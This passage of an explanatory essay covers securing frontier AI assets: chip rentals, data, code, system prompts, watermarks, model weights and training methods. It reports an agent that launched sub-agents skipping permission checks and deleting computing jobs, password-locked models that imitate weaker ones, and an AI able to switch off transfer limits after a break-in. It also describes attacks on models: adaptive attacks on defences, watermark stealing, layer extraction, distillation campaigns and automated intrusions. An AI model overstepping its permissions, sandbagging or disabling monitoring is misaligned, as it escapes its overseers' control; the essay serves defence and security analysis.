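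However, people can use chips without possessing them. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, but until recently those firms could legally rent the same chips in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its model Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). By August a US agency was studying how Chinese firms rented chips legally (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In early November Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, and *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026)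 describes such rentals as a loophole in American law.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

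"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Operators of linked data centres must add their capacity together, so they cannot stay under the limit by dividing one customer's work among sites. Data centres that already served such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

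The same rule abolished the export category for model weights. A January 2025 regulation had created the category, and the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. US export law now has a detailed control on renting out chips but no separate category for weights.

The rule led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Unnamed sources made this forecast a week after the rule took effect, and they described a delay rather than a halt.

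Better methods can also make up for some of the missing hardware. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned a November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, or weights, but the new rule may delay it until 2027. In the meantime, it released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose that this rate continues and that a lab has a tenth of its rival's hardware. The lab needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to match the rival's present model, which takes

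$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

The rival will have advanced further by then. The calculation assumes that the smaller lab learns of new methods as they appear, so restrictions on chips stay effective for longer if methods spread slowly.

Renting out chips gives their owner one of the advantages of a key, because the owner can cut a customer off. A smuggled chip works until it wears out. A strict ban on renting gives up this advantage if customers turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips. However, a customer who loses access to rented chips keeps any model they have finished training.

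### Training data

Much of a frontier model's training data comes from the public internet, where rivals can collect it too. Rivals cannot easily collect other parts, such as recordings of people at work and answers that developers pay experts to write. Hall and colleagues observe that companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and train their models.

Hiding the data is difficult because so many people help to produce it. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, lost Meta as a client after a breach. In April 2026, Meta started its own Model Capability Initiative (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026), which collected detailed records of employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems. *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*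 (Uko, 2026) reports that participation was compulsory and that Meta suspended the programme in June after the data became visible throughout the company.

A leak like this first harms the people described in the data. How much a rival gains depends on whether it has the hardware and methods to use the data, and on how much similar data it already has. The developer can collect new data after a leak, but that does not reduce the value of what the thief took.

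Data also differs from a key because its purpose is to influence what the model does. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game that other researchers devised. An adversary chooses all but one of the training examples and proposes two candidates for the last one. The developer tosses a coin to choose between them, trains a model, and gives it to the adversary. If no adversary can guess which candidate was used noticeably better than chance, the model keeps every individual example secret.

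Villa and colleagues argue that a model whose answers depend this little on any single training example could not learn to tell a cat from a dog. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 labelled pictures, and changing one label shifts the probability of any given answer by at most one in a million. Changing the labels one by one, until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", shifts that probability by at most 10,000 millionths, or 1%. The model therefore gives almost the same answers whether all its labels were right or all were wrong, so it has learned practically nothing from them.

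Useful models can meet weaker guarantees, which allow each example a small but measurable influence. Villa and colleagues recommend deciding which data are confidential and removing them before training. A developer can instead train a separate version of the model on the confidential data and let only authorized people see its answers.

### Source code

Two incidents in 2026 exposed code belonging to leading developers. On 31 March Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, a programming assistant that customers install on their own computers, and accidentally included a file that exposed the tool's source code. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) attributes the mistake to one missing line in a configuration file. People copied the 512,000 lines of leaked code thousands of times within hours. Programmers also rewrote the tool in other languages, and their version became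 the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

Anthropic could correct the update but could not recall the copies. The leak exposed the tool's design, including some of its defences against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities without its weights. The leaked file was only about 60 megabytes and contained no model, so anyone who copied the tool still needed a capable model to run with it. Customers already had the program in a form that was hard to read, but that is weak protection against AI that is good at reverse engineering.

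The other incident could have done more damage. In June three researchers at the security startup Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's internal code repository through an employee's account. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The researchers told the company, which fixed the flaw within 14 hours. If they had been thieves, OpenAI could have fixed the flaw just as quickly, but it could not have replaced the methods they had read about.

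Different parts of a system's source code need different degrees of secrecy. Most of it is ordinary engineering, some of it reveals valuable methods, and careless programmers occasionally leave credentials in it. Developers following Kerckhoffs's principle would arrange the code so that a leak of the ordinary part does little harm. Credentials should not be in the code at all, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as a basic measure, keeping API keys out of code that runs on customers' devices. Developers can also store the code for their most important methods separately, where fewer accounts can open it.

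### System prompts

Few employees need to read a system prompt, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. But the model processes the prompt in every conversation, and anyone can talk to the model. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

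The reasons for this advice are that developers cannot guarantee that a model will never repeat its instructions, and that users can work out many of the rules from the model's behavior without seeing the exact words. Changing the prompt regularly does not help much, because users can learn about the new one in the same ways.

The more serious problem is what developers put in the prompt. A bank might tell its assistant never to disclose another customer's balance. If the assistant can look up every account, only this instruction protects the customers, and a model may fail to follow it. A safer design is for the bank's database to release a balance only to the customer who has logged in. The bank could then publish the prompt without putting any account at risk, because the security would depend on the login. For the same reason, credentials do not belong in a prompt.

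Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic has released those of its Claude apps since 2024, so users can see the company's instructions to the model. A company may still want to hide a prompt from competitors for commercial reasons, but its customers' security should not depend on the prompt staying secret.

### Safeguards that attackers know about

Attackers learn about safeguards by trying to get past them. When the system refuses a request, they know the attempt failed, and they can keep trying until something works. Researchers who test a safeguard therefore assume that the attacker knows how it works, as cryptographers do when testing a cipher.

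Tests without this assumption can be very misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences for language models. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The earlier tests had mainly measured how the defences performed against attackers who had not studied them.

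Villa and colleagues build the same assumption into a mathematical definition of security. Suppose that a model gives acceptable answers with probability *p* when nobody is attacking it, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p* anyway. An attacker's advantage is the additional failure that the attacker can cause:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{failure under attack}) - (1-p)$$

If a model normally fails 1% of the time and an attacker can raise this to 5%, the attacker's advantage is 4 percentage points. A system meets the definition for a chosen limit if no attacker with realistic computing power can gain an advantage above that limit, even after reading the whole design. In one version of the definition, the attacker also has the weights.

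Villa and colleagues then consider a system in which one model proposes answers and another, the filter, accepts or rejects them. They prove that if each model is secure for its own task, the combination is secure too, even if the developer does not hide the filter. But it is hard to establish that each model is secure because, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can exactly define a correct or useful answer for a general-purpose system. Developers of safeguards therefore have to rely much more on expert testing than cryptographers do, who can define precisely what it means to read a message without the key.

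Secrecy can still help as an additional layer. A system that quietly flags suspicious accounts for review reveals less to attackers than one that refuses at once. Developers can also close accounts and limit the number of attempts, which they could not do if the attacker had the weights. The Business Times reports that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.AI's large model. But attackers adapt to such measures. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot switched between methods of access to avoid detection while distilling American models. A developer can reasonably keep its detection rules private if it has also tested how well they work against attackers who know them.

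### Watermarks with a real key

A watermark for AI text is a hidden statistical pattern that shows which model produced the text. Developers can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to watermarks almost literally. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a simple version. Its co-authors include Jonathan Katz, who also co-wrote the textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*.

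A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model chooses each token, the watermarking software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary, say half, on a "green" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The list changes from token to token, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

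If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green each time, and *G* of the *T* tokens in a text are green, the evidence for a watermark is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

*z* is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected by chance. With *γ* at one half, an ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens. If 140 are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the probability of a count that high by chance is about 1 in 130 million.

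Everything about a watermark except its key can be public. Google DeepMind described its watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and released code for it. Other developers can use the code with keys they generate and keep secret. Each key is random, and only the software that adds or checks the watermark needs it.

Whether a watermark's key stays hidden in use depends on the design. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that for less than $50 an attacker could learn enough from a model's watermarked text to forge or remove several existing watermarks. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a design that avoids this, in which nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish watermarked text from the model's normal output. Even if the key stays secret, people can still remove a watermark by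 thoroughly rewriting the text.

If a developer gives the watermark key to everyone who wants to check a text, all of them can also forge the watermark. The developer can instead keep the key and offer checking as an online service, but unless it limits how often people can use the service, they can keep editing a text until the service no longer detects the watermark. If someone steals the key, changing it protects only text written afterwards. The developer still needs the old key to recognize older text, so the thief can still produce forgeries that appear to date from before the change.

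## Can a few people guard the weights?

A model's weights are stored on servers in data centres. Customers never need to see them, and neither do most of the developer's own engineers, since they can send the model questions and read its answers. This makes the weights the nearest thing to a key among a frontier developer's large assets.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes the best-known case for concentrating on the weights. RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior or security staff at frontier AI companies. The first of the report's two reasons is how much a thief gains. Finished weights combine the results of everything expensive about training, including the hardware, the data and the methods. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights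 avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their jobs. Rivals can often collect or buy the same training data. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them do not need unrestricted access to them, so software can load the weights and return only the answers. In 2026 RAND drew the same contrast with algorithmic insights, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

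Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers, so an employee who leaves for a rival cannot take the weights along by accident.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's report lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could expect to stop:

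| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Plausibly, most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

The report recommends keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. People take laptops out of the building and use them to read email and install programs. The report also recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

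In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. About 5% of the company's employees worked on security. In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten main controls, one of which rejects any operation on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the login details are valid. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour. OpenAI reportedly adopted a rule in 2025 that blocks its systems from connecting to the internet unless staff have expressly approved the connection.

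Requiring a second person's approval makes theft much less likely. Suppose that 50 people can request access and that each has a 1% chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year. If one thief can act alone, the chance of theft that year is 39%. If two thieves have to cooperate, it is about 9%. With only five people, requiring two thieves lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.1%. These figures assume that an honest colleague always spots a dishonest request, which is optimistic if the colleague approves dozens of routine requests a week.

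Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and insiders without access to the weights. They are not designed to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. That roughly rules out levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale.

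A developer that limits access to twenty people also has to limit what their AI agents can do, because each agent can act with its user's access and may act without the user's knowledge. The same report describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents, so staff learned of the agents only from the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

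### How size slows a thief

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 megabyte a second,

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{6}\text{ bytes per second}} = 2\times10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 23\text{ days}$$

Copying two terabytes of weights at 100 kilobytes a second takes about 231 days. Data centre connections are much faster, so a developer that wants the size of its weights to make them harder to steal has to limit the speed of outgoing traffic.

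Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of such outbound transfer limits in 2025. It said it aims to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. The company said that setting the limits had also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

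The limits work by giving the defenders more time to notice a theft. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day, a thief who needs 23 days has a 31% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 231 days has a chance of about 1 in 140,000.

The table compares the weights with smaller secrets:

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabyte a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
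|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | 231 days |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |
| A long document on training methods | 1 megabyte | At once | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | At once | At once | At once |

Compression is the most obvious way to get around a limit. Engineers routinely store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to make models cheaper to run, and the model usually loses only a little quality. A thief might accept a larger loss and repair some of the damage with further training.

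Thieves can also split the data across many channels. Ten connections at 100 kilobytes a second carry as much as one at a megabyte a second, so the developer has to limit the total. That limit cannot be very low if the same network serves customers. Suppose a service sends out 100 billion tokens of text a day at about four bytes each, which is 400 gigabytes a day, or 4.6 megabytes a second. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of it would need 500 days to send the full weights and 125 days to send the compressed version. The developer can make this harder by letting only text through and by rerunning a sample of questions to check whether the model gives the answers that were sent.

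A thief can send data so slowly that it looks like ordinary traffic. If this lowers the daily chance of detection from 5% to 0.1%, a theft that lasts 231 days has a 79% chance of success. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, so the delay matters more to a commercial rival than to someone who only needs a dangerous model.

None of this helps against a thief who can reach the machines in person. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

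### From terabytes to 32 bytes

Developers can encrypt stored weights with a public cipher such as AES and a 256-bit (32-byte) key. This comes close to what Kerckhoffs had in mind. A few people can control the key, or a special device can hold it without revealing it to anyone. A thief who takes the encrypted file gets nothing useful.

However, the secret is now a 32-byte key, which is too small for a transfer limit to protect. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup needs only that key to read them. The developer should therefore limit the movement of encrypted weights too. It can re-encrypt the weights with a new key at any time, but a thief who has both the old file and the old key can still open that file.

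The larger problem is that, in practice, the weights must be decrypted for the model to run. To produce each token, the chips multiply numbers that represent the text by the decrypted weights. Cryptographers know how to calculate with encrypted numbers, but the technique is far too slow for a frontier model. Every group of servers that runs the model therefore has readable weights in its memory, and an attacker who controls those servers can try to copy the weights.

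Protected hardware, which the industry calls confidential computing, narrows this gap. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software on it and signs the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature. It releases the key to the weights only if the fingerprint matches software that the developer has approved.
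4. The server decrypts the weights inside a protected area, which even the data centre's own administrators cannot read.

This reduces the number of people who can read the weights, especially when another company owns the servers, but not to zero. The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who can approve software, because an approved program with a hidden flaw could leak the weights from inside the protected area.

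In October 2025, academic teams described how someone with physical access to a server could break the protection by placing a small device between its processor and its memory. One such device cost less than $1,000 to build and let the researchers extract the keys that prove a machine is genuine. With such a key, an attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one and ask the key server for the weights. Chip manufacturers generally say they do not guarantee that their products will stop attackers who can handle the machine. The protection therefore works best against remote attackers and curious administrators, and developers still need guards at the data centre.

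Another idea is to make the model itself depend on a key. Researchers have trained image classifiers that work properly only on images scrambled with a secret key, so a thief who has the weights but not the key gets poor answers. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues similarly trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They were testing how well developers can uncover hidden abilities. They found that further training on a few good examples often restored the abilities without the password, and a thief with the weights could do the same training.

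Such a key would also be hard to change. The model learned during training to respond to one particular key, so its owner would have to retrain it to respond to another, and the stolen copy would still respond to the old one. An encryption key is easy to replace because, unlike a key built into the weights, it is separate from the thing it protects.

### A stolen copy keeps working

A developer cannot rotate stolen weights as it would a stolen key. Even after the developer trains a new model, the thief can still run, modify and give away the old one.

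The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because filters and account checks run on the developer's servers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic offered its model Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its skill at cyberattacks, and the public model, Fable 5, has the same weights with broader filters. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, which gives developers a weak substitute for key rotation. This helps most against commercial theft, since few customers would pay a thief for last year's model. It helps less against misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon will be just as able to do so in five years, although the weapon will do less harm if defenders have found protection against it by then.

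The two best-known leaks happened after developers had shared weights with other organizations, and neither required a break-in at the developer. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes, so it was much easier to move than a current frontier model. RAND treats a model that anyone can download as impossible to protect, since guarding the developer's own copy no longer keeps the weights secret.

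Frontier developers today mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights, but serving customers still requires making more copies of the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. A company that used 100,000 of these chips to serve one model could have up to 4,000 readable copies in operation.

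Suppose each copy has a 0.01% chance of leaking in a year. Under the simple formula for people and copies, weights with five trustworthy holders and 4,000 copies have a 64% chance of staying secret for the year, compared with 95% for the five holders alone. The copies are not really independent, because they run the same software under the same controls. That could make a leak less likely, but it also means one flaw could expose all of them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, but it expects the problem to grow as it adds data centres whose operators differ in how well they handle security.

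### Copying a model through its answers

A cipher's key should stay secret however many messages its owner encrypts with it. Weights come close to this standard, since nobody has reconstructed a whole frontier model from its answers. But in 2024 a team that included Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The team worked out the layer by comparing many of these scores, which the interface partly revealed. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

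Distillation is a bigger problem because it works without the weights. A rival that trains its own model on the original model's answers gets only some of the original's abilities, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many could have passed for ordinary heavy users. Critics replied that Anthropic was in a poor position to complain about copying, because it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. The American government's accusations against Moonshot followed in July.

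The number of these exchanges is easier to establish than how much they helped. If each of DeepSeek's contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had trained its V3 model. But developers use far less data in the last stages of training, where good examples of reasoning and programming are most useful. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as programming, cyberattacks and biology. Even the smallest of the three campaigns may have been large enough to succeed by that measure.

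Anthropic's main defence is to show customers less of how the model works through a problem. It summarizes the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text between the steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. In August the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as not yet highly robust against people who try to get round them.

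If distillation defences work, they make the weights more attractive to steal, because a rival that can no longer learn easily from a model's answers has more reason to risk a break-in. Anthropic expects this, and expects stricter checks on customers to have the same effect. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.

### A break-in and a test

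In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal Slack messages.

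Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as less serious. It said that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, after spending days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the intruders did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

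The accounts of the timing are compatible if Cathedral counted only from when it turned to the outside software. On either account, the intruders got into the systems that many employees use every day but not into the ones that hold the weights. A developer that concentrates its protection on a small area would hope for this result. It is weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because Cathedral reported its findings and Anthropic then shut it out. A spy would have kept quiet and used the messages to learn who had access to the weights. Internal messages can also contain methods, which a thief can read without breaking into any other system.

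In December, the British government's AI Security Institute tested AI models on a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

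Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

Outbound transfer limits are meant for the period after such a break-in. In 5 hours and 18 minutes, a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second can carry about 19 gigabytes, or 1% of a 2-terabyte model. A security team that was watching would still have weeks to notice the theft and stop it. The limit would have to run on separate equipment that the attacker could not control from inside the network. Otherwise, an AI system skilled enough to break in might switch it off.

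## How long can training methods stay secret?

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect training methods, or algorithmic insights. Nineteen gigabytes is only 1% of a 2-terabyte model, but it can hold about 19,000 long documents on how to train one. Some methods are short enough to steal without a computer.

### Three methods of different sizes

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. The large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one, so each correct prediction saves a step. A rule for rejecting bad predictions keeps the output statistically the same as if the large model had generated it alone. Researchers at Google reported in November 2022 that this made a model two to three times as fast. The idea fits in a sentence, and a good engineer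 who overheard it could probably work out the rest.

Muon takes a little longer to explain. During training, software repeatedly calculates corrections to the model's weights. A few strong patterns usually dominate each correction, so the model learns little from the weaker ones. Muon evens them out. It applies this formula five times to the strength *s* of every pattern:

$$s \leftarrow 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

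Muon is a training method that makes the patterns in each update to a model's weights nearly equal in strength. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it cut the time needed to train a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, a saving of 21%. Its inventors published it, and nine months later Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it had trained with a version of Muon.

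A complete training pipeline is far bigger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a custom system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to pass on in conversation. But at 50 bytes a line, 50,000 lines come to 2.5 megabytes, which a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second can send in 25 seconds.

### What makes a method hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their July 2026 study for RAND partly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each kind of theft would be for attackers of different abilities, and how well various defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, then compared the attack and defence ratings to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

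These ratings are informed opinions, since nobody has good statistics on stolen AI methods. Most of the experts worked in security, and the study lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety, so they were better placed to judge whether a measure would stop a spy than how much it would slow research.

The study names four properties that affect how hard a method is to protect: its size, how many people need access to it, where it is stored or written down, and whether outsiders can detect it by observing the product. Two more affect its value to a thief. Transferability is how easily the method works in other models or on other hardware, and shelf life is how long it stays useful and unknown to others. Applied to the three examples, as if they were still secret, the properties look roughly like this:

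| | Speculative decoding | Muon | A full training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | One formula and some code | Tens of thousands of lines |
| Who needs it | Engineers who run models | Engineers who train models | Several teams, each for a part |
| Where it exists | Code and people's heads | Code and people's heads | Code, documents and habits |
| Visible from outside | Partly, because text may arrive in bursts | Hardly | Hardly |
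| Transferable | To most language models | To small and very large models | Only partly |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose central idea could leak through an overheard phone call. This is an impression, since they did not score methods and calculate a correlation. Still, a developer cannot assume that its most valuable methods will be too large to steal easily.

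Shelf life can be expressed as a head start. Cutting training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes makes training about 1.26 times as efficient. If algorithmic progress improves efficiency threefold a year, as RAND's study estimates, a gain of that size corresponds to

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.26}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5 \text{ months}$$

of ordinary progress. This assumes that the gain on a small model carries over to a large one. A developer with twenty such secrets could have a lead of several years, if the gains added up and no rival found any of them.

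### Forty-four ways to steal a method

RAND's researchers list 44 ways in which someone could steal a method. They took 38 of them from the earlier study of weights, sometimes with changes, and added six:

- getting information from former employees;
- drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
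- reading screens over people's shoulders;
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place the thief can reach.

Five of these six involve people, conversations or screens. The workshop's participants consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat, including employees giving something away without realizing it. Researchers expect to discuss their work at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

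Some of these routes require very little skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to get sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Other routes are more exotic. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as people talked near it.

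An AI assistant can also bypass access restrictions. If it can search all of a company's code, it may repeat a secret formula to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file that contains it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a California criminal case in which OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 30 September. Somebody had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and technical progress.

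The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He had no authority to enter the room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in the Wall Street Journal.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of such theft, but prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). In late November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, and The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was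 spying for the Saudi government.

The recorder shows how little data a thief needs, regardless of who planted it or what it captured. An hour of clear speech takes up about 7 megabytes, and a transcript roughly 50 kilobytes. A device that stores sound until someone retrieves the device doesn't have to send anything over the company's network.

### What the five levels would require

The RAND study defines five security levels for methods, corresponding to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A developer also has to protect its weights, partly because they can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

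| Level | Examples of new measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep experimental models off the public internet; watch important computers for signs of intrusion |
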